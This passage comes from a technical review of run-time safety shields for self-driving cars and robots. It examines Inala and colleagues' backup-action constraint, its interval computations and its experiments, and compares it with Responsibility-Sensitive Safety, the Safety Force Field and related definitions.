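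Researchers can calculate the probability of an accident only by supplying other probabilities as inputs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes failure rates for the parts of self-driving cars. With assumed failure rates for the driving software that differed by a factor of ten, the probability of a minor accident over 9,100 hours was roughly 0.1% in one case and 1.2% in the other. The public is likely to ask for such figures, but they can be no more reliable than the assumed failure rates.

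The shield itself can also be probabilistic. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) consider robots subject to random disturbances, such as wind. They count a state as recoverable if the backup controller will bring the robot safely to a stable region with probability at least 1 − ε. Their theorem covers a single step. They explain that their assumptions rule out a guarantee for unlimited time, because at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the robot out of the safe set.

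Small risks at each step add up quickly. If each step independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure and there are ten steps a second, the probability of at least one failure is 3.5% after an hour and 97% after a hundred hours. Inala and colleagues can prove safety for unlimited time only because nothing in their model is random and a person who meets the assumptions never has a lapse.

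A robot with a weaker theorem can be just as safe. Li and Bastani's shield prevented every failure in tests with simulated particles and a cart balancing a pole, even though they had sped up the calculations in ways that invalidated the guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its proof also has an invariant, which is that the backup controller can return the system to a safe region with probability at least 1 − ε.

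Probabilistic shields can be less cautious than worst-case shields, and they suit hard-to-predict behavior, such as that of pedestrians. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accepts a weaker guarantee in return, and notes that the guarantee's meaning is somewhat unintuitive, which may reduce users' trust in the method.

As a compromise, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges, proving safety within each range, and using probability only for whether the car is really in the range it has selected. They object to choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because this "simply buries the problem". The objection applies to the backup set too. Starting B at 3 m/s² because nearly everyone brakes at least that hard only moves the uncertainty about the remaining drivers out of the theorem and into P(F).

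The theorem does not guarantee safety with everyone, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dismiss as "Utopia". It also does not guarantee that the robot will make progress, since a robot that never starts moving satisfies the theorem.

Finally, the theorem does not limit the harm of a collision. The model assigns −∞ to any contact, so a bump at walking pace is as bad as a crash at full speed, and so the shield does not select the least harmful action once an assumption has failed. When the driver with the worn brakes is 16.7 metres behind, the robot takes its backup action, braking at 4 m/s², and the driver hits it at a relative speed of 8 m/s. If the road ahead were clear, the robot could have avoided the collision by braking at 2 m/s².

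## The run-time check and its test on eighteen people

The theorem holds only if the shield can check, before each robot action, whether the resulting state is recoverable. There are too many possible human responses to try each one. Even if a driver had only three ways to brake at each step, the 67-step stop from 20 metres per second would allow 3⁶⁷ sequences, or about 10³², and a realistic backup set B contains infinitely many actions. Inala and colleagues therefore compute with whole sets of states.

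### One pass through the shield

At every time step, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the action r that the ordinary controller proposes and computes x′, the state just after that action.
2. It forms a set S₀ that contains only x′.
3. From S₀ it computes S₁, a set that contains every state the cars could reach in one step if the robot takes r* and the person takes any action from B. It computes S₂ from S₁ in the same way, and so on up to Sₖ.
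4. It checks that every one of these sets lies inside the safe set, and that Sₖ contains only resting states.
5. If so, the robot carries out r. Otherwise it carries out r*.

At the next time step, the shield checks again from the new state, so a rejected action makes the robot brake for only one step if the controller's next proposed action passes. The shield needs the current positions, speeds and headings of both cars, but no forecast of where the person is going.

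Inala and colleagues illustrate this with two runs at an intersection. In one, the robot crosses first, because the person could still avoid it by braking slightly. In the other, the person arrives first, so the shield makes the robot brake and the person crosses ahead of it.

The published listing of the shield has an error that anyone programming from it would need to correct. In the first round of step 3, it applies the controller's action r, although x′ already includes that action. By the definition of a recoverable state, the robot takes r* in every round. The incorrect line appears to be left over from the earlier draft, in which Inala and colleagues started the check from the state before the robot had acted.

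### Computing with intervals

The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute in a fraction of a second. The shield therefore uses an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains all the reachable states and possibly some others. If the larger set is safe, the exact one is too. The shield may reject a recoverable state, but it never accepts an unrecoverable one, so the theorem still holds. Computer scientists call this technique abstract interpretation, and also use it to prove that a program is correct for all inputs without running it on each one.

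Inala and colleagues use intervals, which record only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. For a car that brakes along a straight line, with time step τ, their formulas amount to this:

- speed: from v_low − b_high·τ to v_high − b_low·τ, but never below zero
- position: from p_low − v_high·τ to p_high + v_high·τ

Here b_low and b_high are the weakest and hardest braking in B.

Suppose a person's car starts at position 0 with a speed of 3, the time step is 1, and braking slows the car by between 0.5 and 1 per step. The hardest braking gives speeds of 3, 2 and 1 in successive steps, so the car stops at 6. The weakest gives 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the car stops at 10.5.

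| After step | Possible speeds | True positions | Computed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 | −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 5.5 | −5.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.5 | 6 to 7.5 | −7.5 to 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 6 to 9 | −9 to 9 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 6 to 10 | −10 to 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 to 10.5 | −10.5 to 10.5 |

The computed interval is 21 units long instead of the true 4.5 because the position formula lets the car move backwards as fast as forwards. This is a valid over-approximation, since a car never moves further along an axis than its speed allows, whichever way it points. But the computed interval includes positions below 6, which a car that stays in its lane can't reach.

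The extra distance this requires depends on where the person is. Suppose the robot is following the person, both are moving at a speed of 3, and the robot's backup action is to brake at 1. The robot stops after 6 units and the person travels at least as far, so the robot needs only the minimum distance the safe set prescribes. But the shield has to allow for the person ending up 10.5 units behind their starting point, so it requires an extra gap of 16.5 units, which is more than five time steps of driving at that speed. At a crossing, the shield still treats a car that has already passed through as a possible obstacle until it is 10.5 units past the crossing.

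If the person is behind the robot, only the upper end of the interval matters, and it is exact. The person needs up to 10.5 units to stop and the robot needs 6, so the gap has to be 4.5. The shield requires no more than that if it computes the robot's own position exactly.

Moving the lower end of the position interval forward by v_low·τ would remove the waste in this example and give exactly 6 to 10.5. On a real road, intervals would still waste some space. They form a box aligned with the coordinate axes, and a car driving diagonally cannot reach its corners. They also lose the relationships between quantities, for example, that a car that has braked hard is both slower and less far along.

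Inala and colleagues mention two tighter kinds of set, polytopes (flat-sided shapes that can tilt with the direction of travel) and ellipsoids. For robot arms, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) encloses each link of the arm and each part of the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. A program can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. Tighter shapes generally take longer to compute, and the shield has to finish its k rounds before every action.

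### Three tasks and three controllers

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulation. In the merging task, the robot and the person come from two lanes that join into one. In the crossing task, they approach an intersection at right angles. In the turning task, the robot turns left across the path of a person driving straight on. In each task, both try to get through first. The simulation represents the cars as rectangles, and a run counts as unsafe if they overlap.

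They compared three controllers:

- The *aggressive controller* heads for its goal as fast as possible and ignores people. Where the route bends, it follows intermediate goals that the designers set by hand.
- The *predictive controller* plans ahead, with a reward for progress and a large penalty for a collision. It assumes that the person will keep their current speed and direction. To find a good plan it uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many random plans, keeps the best ones, and samples again in their neighbourhood.
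- The *shielded controller* is the aggressive controller with the shield added.

The robot's backup action r* was to brake at 1 without steering. The person's backup set B contained every action that brakes at 0.5 to 1 and steers up to 18 degrees to either side. The robot therefore relied on people to brake at least half as hard as it did.

The simulated people followed the *social force model*, a standard model of pedestrians in which one imaginary force pulls each person towards their goal and others push them away from walls, robots and other people. Inala and colleagues averaged the results over 100 simulations. They plot the unsafe rates and times but don't give the numbers, and compare them only in words.

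With simulated people, the aggressive controller was unsafe very often. The predictive controller was unsafe less often, but took much longer to reach its goal. The shielded controller was always safe, and only slightly slower than the aggressive one.

The perfect safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Inala and colleagues had chosen r* and B to be as aggressive as possible while still keeping the simulated people safe. The record also cannot be attributed to the theorem, because people who follow the social force model do not make the worst-case plans that the theorem assumes. Even without tuning, 100 runs with no failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The more informative result is that settings strict enough to prevent every collision hardly slowed the robot down.

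### Other backup actions

Two more experiments with simulated people changed the robot's backup action. In the first, the robot drove on a two-lane highway while the person merged from an on-ramp. The robot's backup action was to pull over to the side of the road, steering based on its current position, instead of stopping in its lane. The shielded controller was again always safe, and much faster than the predictive one.

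The other experiment tested a way to keep the robot from stopping in the middle of an intersection, which is illegal in many places. Inala and colleagues marked the intersection in the turning task as a no-stop zone. Inside the zone, the robot's backup action was to drive out of the intersection and then brake. The robot never stopped in the intersection with this backup action, but sometimes did with the original one. Both versions were always safe. The new one took slightly longer, probably because the robot could enter the intersection only when it was safe to drive all the way through.

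These experiments show that a designer can change the emergency maneuver without changing the algorithm. The theorem requires drivers to expect the maneuver the robot uses, but the experiments don't establish whether real drivers expect a robot to pull over or to keep going through an intersection.

### Eighteen people at a keyboard

In the test with real people, 18 participants drove the other car with the arrow keys. They were told to put safety first, but to drive aggressively and try to reach the goal before the robot.

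The aggressive controller was again the fastest but often unsafe. The shielded controller was much safer, though no longer always safe. The predictive controller was somewhat safer than the shielded one and considerably slower. In a workshop version of the paper, Inala and colleagues describe the shielded controller as almost as safe as the predictive one. These results do not support the heading above them, which is that the method "ensures safety for real humans".

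Inala and colleagues blame the settings, which they had tuned aggressively on simulated people. They expect that more conservative settings, fitted to data from real drivers, would make the robot safer, but they don't report testing any.

This explanation is plausible, because aggressive settings leave little room for error. In the example above, a person who follows the robot at a speed of 3 and brakes at 0.5 needs 10.5 units to stop. They need 12.8 if they brake at 0.4, and 13.5 if they brake at 0.5 but start one time step late. Either change makes them hit a robot that left a gap of exactly 4.5.

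In a simulation, the program has the exact state of both cars and an exact model of how they move, so bad sensors and worn brakes cannot have caused the collisions. If the program was correct and the runs started from suitable states, the theorem implies that every person who collided with the shielded robot failed to meet the theorem's assumptions in that run. They may have braked too weakly or too late, not expected the robot to brake, or cared more about winning than about avoiding a collision.

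Better settings could help with all of these except the last, since no choice of r* or B protects against a person who would rather collide than lose the race. The published results don't separate these cases, so they don't show how much changing the settings could help.

Late responses are a likely cause. A simulated person starts to react immediately because the forces on it depend on where the cars are at that moment, but a person at a keyboard has to notice the danger and press a key. Settings tuned on simulated people don't account for this delay.

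### What the test leaves open

Eighteen people are too few to establish that the predictive controller is safer than the shielded one. Suppose, for illustration, that each person drove once with each controller, and that one run with the predictive controller and three with the shielded one ended in a collision. If both controllers were equally safe and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 60% of the time. The difference between the shielded and aggressive controllers was larger and is more likely to be real.

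The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of planning around people from the effect of the shield. The predictive controller plans around people but has no shield, while the shielded controller ignores people until the shield intervenes. Since the shield works with any controller, the natural next test would be to add it to the predictive controller, a combination Inala and colleagues did not include. This might be safer than either controller they tested, because the robot would seldom get close enough to depend on the person's emergency response.

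The collision rates do not apply to real roads either. The participants had nothing to lose in a collision and had been told to race, so they probably took more risks than they would in a car. On the other hand, they were watching the screen and knew that the other car was about to cross their path, whereas drivers on a road are often not looking.

The experiment gives good evidence that the shield can make a reckless controller much safer while adding little time, but no evidence that people meet the assumptions closely enough for the guarantee to apply to them.

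### When the check intervenes too early

A shield can also be more cautious than necessary because it allows an ordinary action only if the robot could safely switch to its backup action immediately afterwards. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this can stop a robot whose ordinary plan is safe, because the backup action would not be safe at that moment.

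In simulations, the ordinary check kept a robot in a narrow hallway from ever reaching its goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through repeatedly at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. The robot's backup action was to go to the pocket and wait. Between the pocket and the goal was a point past which the robot could still reach the goal but could no longer get back to the pocket in time. The ordinary check did not let the robot pass that point, so the robot kept retreating to the pocket.

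An alternative method called *gatekeeper* checks many possible times for the switch, in this case up to ten seconds ahead, and lets the robot continue its ordinary plan if at least one of them works. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal. Averaged over five trials, it followed its ordinary controller 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the check after a single step.

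In Kim and colleagues' highway example, the robot's own lane was clear. Its backup action was to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle was in the lane between. With the single-step check, the robot left its lane although it could have continued straight. A robot that must always keep its backup action available may have to take it just before it becomes unavailable, even if no danger has arisen. With gatekeeper, the robot stayed in its lane throughout.

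Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts the ordinary controller's action in every state where the single-step check does. When they ran its extra search over switching times in parallel, the hallway computation averaged 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as the single-step check.

The obstacles in these simulations did not react to the robot. The method would be harder to justify with people, because switching later is safe only if nothing goes wrong in the meantime, so the robot would need to know what the person might do during those extra seconds. The assumptions of Inala and colleagues are not enough to predict this, because the person may have allowed for r* but not for the robot's ordinary plan.

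A robot can also avoid needless emergency stops by choosing better ordinary actions. The aggressive controller ignores the shield, so the robot drives at full speed until the shield makes it brake. *SHARP* accounts for future interventions by predicting what the person might do and weighing progress now against the risk of a disruptive emergency maneuver later. In simulated driving with human trajectories recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, it did better than a planner that used the same predictions but ignored the shield.

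### Later shields and their models of people

Later shields differ mainly in what they assume about the people around the robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* uses a shield for robot arms, by Thumm and Althoff, with a structure similar to the one for cars. At each step, the program appends a braking maneuver to the arm's intended movement and checks the whole sequence. If the sequence passes, the arm makes the intended movement. Otherwise, it performs the braking maneuver from the last sequence that passed. The arm brakes along the path it was already going to follow. The check covers the space that each part of the person's body could reach, so it does not depend on an emergency response from the person.

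Some shields for driving rely on a much stronger assumption about people than Inala and colleagues make. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) adds a shield to a controller that learned to merge by trial and error. Before the robot changes lanes, the shield predicts where each nearby vehicle will be if it keeps its current speed. If the lane change would put the robot in a vehicle's predicted path, the robot slows down instead. This takes very little computation, but a driver who accelerates to close the gap can enter space that the shield predicted would be empty.

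Others return to something close to the worst-case model. *Towards Responsible AI* considers two cars that approach an intersection without traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA. The shield must prevent a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, even though the robot observes that car with a delay. The calculation is manageable because it records each car's distance from the intersection in 2-metre steps, from 0 to 100 metres. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield intervenes, because the other car may have done more in the meantime. This delay in the robot's sensing is separate from the person's response delay.

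Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, apply the worst-case model to U-turns across traffic. They use the value V, which measures how large a gap the robot can guarantee against a hostile driver, in two places. The planner starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a plan, and V steers this process away from dangerous plans. The shield then changes the robot's next action as little as possible, subject to the following condition for each of the other cars:

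∇V(x) · ẋ ≥ −α(V(x)) − ε for every action h of that car.

The function α is zero when V is zero and grows with V. The robot may therefore let V fall while V is large, but must slow the fall as V approaches zero. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found their method safer and more efficient than the leading alternatives they tested.

The slack variable ε relaxes the condition but carries a large penalty. Without it, the program would have no solution when no action satisfies the condition for all the cars at once. But the proof that V stays above zero requires ε to be zero. The penalty is proportional to ε², so a very small ε adds almost nothing to it, and the best solution uses a little slack whenever the shield has to alter the planned action.

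Yang and colleagues also compute V for one other car at a time, so they can reuse the same table in any traffic. But a robot may be able to avoid either of two cars alone and still be unable to avoid both at once, for example when they close in from the front and the rear.

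## Related definitions that also rely on other people braking

The backup-action constraint is one of several definitions of safety that assume people will brake. Four others are similar enough to compare directly: passive friendly safety, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Safety Force Field, and a protocol in which every car keeps a backup plan. All of them require enough room for somebody to stop. They differ in who must leave that room, and therefore in what a robot may do when a person is driving behind it.

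### Passive friendly safety

Passive safety allows a collision only when the robot is already standing still. A robot can satisfy this by stopping right in front of someone who is moving too fast to stop. Maček and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to stop early enough for the other party to stop too. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* gives a distance that achieves this, with a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera.

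Suppose the robot moves at speed v and brakes at rate b. The person moves at up to speed V, takes a time δ to respond, and can then brake at b_p or harder. If the robot can start braking at once, it has to keep these distances:

- passive safety: v²/2b + V·v/b
- passive friendly safety: v²/2b + V·v/b + V·δ + V²/2b_p

Here v²/2b is the robot's stopping distance. The robot needs v/b seconds to stop, and V·v/b is how far the person can move towards it in that time. The two extra terms are the distances the person covers before responding and while braking.

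For example, take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 m/s², and a person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second, responds after half a second and brakes at 2 m/s². Passive safety requires 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 metres. At that distance the robot stops just as the person reaches it, still at full walking speed. Passive friendly safety adds 0.75 metres for the response and 0.56 for the person's braking, which makes 3.3 metres. (The full formula also allows for the interval between the robot's decisions. If the robot decides every tenth of a second and might be accelerating at 1 m/s² in between, it needs another half metre.)

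With the same figures, including the delay, the backup-action constraint requires only 1.8 metres plus whatever minimum distance the safe set prescribes. This is less than even passive safety requires, because the constraint assumes the person will respond while the robot is still braking. Passive friendly safety allows for the person walking on at full speed until the robot has stopped. If the person is looking at a phone and never responds, a robot that started braking at 1.8 metres would still be moving at about 0.1 metres per second when they touched, whereas one that kept the passive friendly distance would have stopped.

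Passive friendly safety therefore guarantees that the robot will be at rest before any contact, whatever people do, provided that nobody moves faster than V. It also guarantees that once the robot is at rest, the person can still avoid it. The proof of the first guarantee covers every possible run of the model, but the proof of the second shows only that at least one run ends in a stop without a collision. That is a weak requirement, especially as the formal model sets no limit on how hard the person can brake. The person's real protection is the distance, which gives enough room to stop to anyone who responds within δ and brakes at b_p or harder.

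### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Because courts decide afterwards what was reasonable, the legal standard is of little use to an engineer. With Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they try to state the duty in formulas.

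For two cars driving in the same direction, the safe distance is

d = v_r·δ + ½·a·δ² + (v_r + a·δ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula allows the rear car to accelerate at up to a during the response delay δ and assumes that it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car may brake at up to b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the delay is one second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 3 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 80.7 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 80.7 − 25 = 76.7 metres.

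When the gap becomes shorter than this, the situation is "dangerous" and both cars must make a *proper response*. For the time δ, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max.

The proof resembles the one for the backup-action constraint. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation. When one begins, the gap is just long enough for the proper response, so the rear car either gets back to a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. The proof covers every response within the limits, as Inala and colleagues' proof covers every action in the person's backup set.

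The proof of the distance formula assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. When this assumption fails, cars can collide in ways the formula does not account for. Koopman and colleagues found such a case, in which the rear car braked at 8 m/s² and the front car at 2 m/s². This could happen in practice, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for robots than for people.

RSS has a separate safe distance for sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a robot starts to move over in front of a person who is less than 76.7 metres back, the gap along the road is already unsafe and the sideways gap is about to become unsafe, so the robot must stop moving sideways. If the robot has been in the lane for some time and the person gets too close from behind, the person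 must brake.

The front car does not have to help, for example by speeding up when someone approaches too fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered such a rule but rejected it, because another car ahead might be braking at the same time, and the front car would then have to speed up and slow down at once. Under their rules, each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on a robot's acceleration, so the robot can check its neighbours one at a time and obey the lowest limit.

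RSS also requires the robot to avoid a collision when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. When planning this, the robot assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration until it stops. The backup-action constraint has no such rule. In the earlier example of the driver with worn brakes, RSS would have required the robot to brake more gently if the road ahead was clear.

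If every driver complies, there are no collisions. If only the robot complies, it still never runs into a car ahead, provided that car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. But other cars may run into the robot.

### Later work on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to give a machine-checked proof of the rules for cars in line with each other. It also proves that the rules are optimal in that direction. It then translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so researchers can run it in a simulator. If they test code from a model they have not yet verified, any collision they find is also a counterexample to the model.

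In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. This saves energy but lengthens the car's response delay, because its data have to travel over a wireless link. They add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous.

Suppose a robot follows another car with the limits above. It responds in 0.2 seconds using its own computer and 0.5 seconds using the server, and takes 0.05 seconds to switch between them. The safe distance is 58.8 metres with the server and 50.1 metres if the robot switches and then responds locally. Beyond 58.8 metres, the robot may use the server freely. Between 50.1 and 58.8 metres, it is in the guarded state, where it may keep using the server but must prepare to switch by setting up its local software to brake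 at once if needed. Below 50.1 metres, it switches back and brakes. Dehler and colleagues tested this method in simulation and on a real car, and report better safety than earlier methods of dividing the computing. However, the robot can use the server less often.

This extension works because a robot can measure its own delay, though it has no comparable way to determine how long the driver behind will take to respond.

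*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a car can help other road users by departing from its proper response. For example, a driver might brake harder than b_max to avoid hitting a child in the road. If responsibility depended only on who broke the rules, this driver would get the blame for doing the right thing. The paper instead proposes measuring causal responsibility directly, and a robot could use that measure when it learns how to move among others.

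*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility by experiment. It keeps the path of the car that caused the danger fixed and replaces the endangered car's response with a reference driver's. RSS is one of three references, but only as an auxiliary check. The main reference brakes by degrees, which according to the paper is closer to how drivers brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. The same objection to switching applies to the shield of Inala and colleagues, which either lets the ordinary controller act or applies the full backup action.

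### The Safety Force Field

The Safety Force Field of Nistér and colleagues replaces most of these separate rules with one principle. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, which for a car is to brake at or above some minimum rate while holding its course or following its lane. The car's *claimed set* is all the space it could pass through, at each future moment, if it braked at any rate from that minimum to the maximum it can achieve. *Criticality Metrics*, in its definition of *Safety Potential (SP)*, adds the formal condition that every permitted way of carrying out the procedure must end in a full stop within finite time.

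Under the principle, each road user must carry out its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before two claimed sets overlap and whenever they do.

The guarantee depends on the fact that a claimed set cannot grow while its owner carries out the procedure. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that must brake at between 3 and 8 m/s² will stop between 25 and 66.7 metres ahead. If it brakes at 5 m/s² for one second, it covers 17.5 metres and slows to 15 m/s. It will then stop between 31.6 and 55 metres from where it started, which is inside the earlier range. If it had held its speed for that second instead, the far end of the range would have moved from 66.7 to 86.7 metres.

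If two claimed sets are about to touch and both drivers start their procedures, neither set grows, so the sets never overlap. Cars in contact would have overlapping sets, so the cars don't collide. The sets are compared at each moment, so the comparison also detects collisions that happen before either car has stopped.

To decide what counts as "at least as good", Nistér and colleagues define a *safety potential* U, which is zero when the claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. One version adds up how long each car would still have been moving after the first overlap. By the chain rule,

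dU/dt = (∂U/∂x_A)·ẋ_A + (∂U/∂x_B)·ẋ_B,

where x_A and x_B are the states of the two cars. Each driver controls one of the two terms. The safety procedure never makes its own term positive, and any other action that lowers U at least as much is also acceptable. If both drivers keep to this, U cannot rise.

Two oncoming cars must both brake when the gap between them has shrunk to the sum of their stopping distances. A car that cuts in too closely must steer back, while the car it threatens must brake but may also swerve away. When one car follows another, only the rear car has to act. The leader does not have to brake, because its braking does not help keep the claimed sets apart, but it may always brake because that is its safety procedure. Any other action it might take is at least as good, so that is allowed too. Nistér and colleagues add that a leading car must keep its right to brake.

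The safety procedure can differ between road users. For an inattentive pedestrian, it can be defined as running in any direction at full speed. The claimed set then contains everywhere the pedestrian could reach, as in the worst-case model. Inala and colleagues cannot use such a backup set, because it would leave no resting states.

The Safety Force Field also differs from RSS in heavy traffic. RSS requires a safe gap either along the road or sideways. When a car pushes slowly and diagonally into a queue, neither gap is safe, so RSS forbids the maneuver even at walking pace. The Safety Force Field considers both directions together and allows it.

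Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls the Safety Force Field a close copy of RSS in new vocabulary, with "safety procedure" for proper response and "critical moment" for danger threshold. Mobileye is a competitor and holds intellectual property rights in RSS, which is a reason to discount its verdict somewhat, but the concepts do correspond. Mobileye also fairly objects that NVIDIA's published description hardly specifies the safety procedure, since the guarantee is only as good as the assumption about how each road user will brake. However, the Safety Force Field's single principle and its joint treatment of both directions are substantive differences from RSS.

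The basic definition does not include a response delay. Nistér and colleagues prefer to state the rule in terms of what a car visibly does, and leave each road user to start responding early enough to comply. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program, can enlarge the claimed sets to allow for uncertain reaction times, but this option is off by default. The program corrects only the robot's steering and acceleration. The other cars may not follow the rule, so the proof no longer rules out a collision with them.

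### A protocol for every car

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) uses the term "backup plan" for something close to a backup action. A car's backup plan is to brake as hard as it can until it stops, which it may do at any time without being at fault. In return, no car may do anything that makes its own or another car's backup plan unsafe.

The cars drive on a grid and take turns moving in each time step. Among cars going the same way, the one in front moves first. The top speed in the simulations is 3 squares per step, and a car can slow by 1 unit of speed per step. A car at top speed therefore travels 2 squares, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 squares to stop. Suppose a slow car, which can stop in a single step without moving, wants to change lanes in front of a car at top speed. If the slow car would end up 3 or fewer squares ahead, the faster car would hit it while following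 its backup plan, so the protocol forbids the lane change.

This is the backup-action constraint applied to everyone, and the safety proof has the same form. At the start, every car has a safe backup plan. Each car then chooses only actions that cause no collision and leave every backup plan safe, so every car still has a safe backup plan at the next step.

The protocol also uses braking in ordinary traffic. A car that wants to change lanes can send a request to a car it would obstruct. The two cars compare how many turns each has gone without progress to decide which one wins. If the requesting car wins, the other must carry out its backup plan to let it in. A car may not send such a request if the other car would have no safe plan even if it braked fully. Inala and colleagues never let the robot demand braking for its own convenience, although a person may have to brake because of where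 the robot has gone.

The theorem assumes that every car follows the protocol, that cars know each other's positions, speeds and intentions, that messages arrive without errors, and that traffic lights control every junction. Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations on each of three road maps and saw no collisions. Their model leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, and it has no response delay, since a follower learns what the leader has done and can brake in the same step. Such a protocol could work for a fleet of connected cars, but human drivers can't exchange these messages or promise to brake at full strength on request.

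### The rear-end case under each definition

The following table compares the five definitions.

| Definition | Who must act | Responses that must succeed | Person's response delay | If other people do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive friendly safety | The robot stops, then the person does | At least one | Included | The robot is still at rest before any contact |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car behind, or both if oncoming | All within the stated limits | Included | The robot still does not hit a car ahead that keeps to its braking limit |
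| Safety Force Field | Everyone whose safety procedure would reduce the overlap | All between minimum and maximum braking | Left to each road user | The robot does not add to the danger, but collisions can happen |
| Protocol of Cai and colleagues | Every car | One, full braking | None | No guarantee |
| Backup-action constraint | The robot leaves room, and the person brakes if necessary | All in the person's backup set | Only if the designer adds it | No guarantee |

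Suppose a robot drives at 20 metres per second and a person drives behind it at the same speed. The person takes a second to respond, then brakes at 3 m/s² or harder.

Under RSS, the person has to keep the 76.7-metre distance, and the robot may brake at up to 8 m/s² at any time, even if the person is much closer. Under the Safety Force Field, the person also has to keep the distance, which is 41.7 metres without a delay and 76.7 metres if the person allows for the same delay and acceleration. Cai and colleagues also let the leader brake as hard as it can and require the car behind to stay far enough back.

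The backup-action constraint of Inala and colleagues makes the robot responsible for keeping the distance. If the robot's backup action is to brake at 4 m/s², and the person behind might accelerate at 2 m/s² before responding, the robot may take an ordinary action only if that action leaves at least 51.7 metres between them. This is shorter than the distance under Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' RSS because the robot has committed to braking more gently. If its backup action were to brake at 8 m/s², the distance would be 76.7 metres, the same as under RSS, and the two definitions would differ only in who has to keep it.

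Passive friendly safety requires a far larger distance between the robot and the person. If the person's top speed is 20 metres per second and the robot brakes at 4 m/s², the formula requires 50 + 100 + 20 + 66.7 = 236.7 metres. The backup-action constraint requires 36.7 metres if the person holds a steady speed during the delay. Half of the 200-metre difference arises because the formula ignores direction. It adds the robot's 50-metre stopping distance, as if the person were coming towards it, although a robot driving away from the person moves 50 metres further away while stopping. The other half is the distance the person covers in the five seconds the robot takes to stop, during which this definition does not rely on any response from them.

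This makes passive friendly safety suitable for slow robots among pedestrians but unworkable on a highway. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore also defines *passive orientation safety*, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view. The robot must be able to stop inside the area it can see, and anyone entering from outside that area must avoid the robot. If the robot looks only forwards, a driver behind it does not restrict it, much as in RSS.

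RSS and the backup-action constraint differ little in practice when the robot merges in front of someone, because both forbid it to cut in too closely. They differ more when a driver tailgates a robot that has done nothing wrong. RSS lets the robot drive on, but under the backup-action constraint the state is no longer recoverable, so the shield makes the robot brake.

If both cars travel at speed v, and the person brakes at 3 m/s² without delay and the robot at 4 m/s², the robot needs a gap behind it of v²/6 − v²/8 = v²/24. If a tailgater stays 5 metres behind and matches its speed, the robot has to slow from 20 to about 11 m/s before it may resume ordinary driving at a steady speed. It cannot speed up again until the tailgater drops back. This will annoy an impatient driver and slow the traffic further back. RSS, the Safety Force Field and the protocol of Cai and colleagues let a leading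 car keep its speed, which is usually more sensible.

However, the backup-action constraint protects a person who follows the robot too closely from a sudden hard stop, provided they anticipate the robot's gentler stop. RSS permits the hard stop and makes the follower responsible for the result.

### Whether people's actions are easier to specify than the robot's

Inala and colleagues present their method as an improvement on RSS. They argue that RSS requires a designer to specify every action a robot may take, which is difficult to do for all situations, and that the published version formally specifies these actions for only a limited number of cases, such as changing lanes. Their method requires the designer to specify only one backup action and one backup set.

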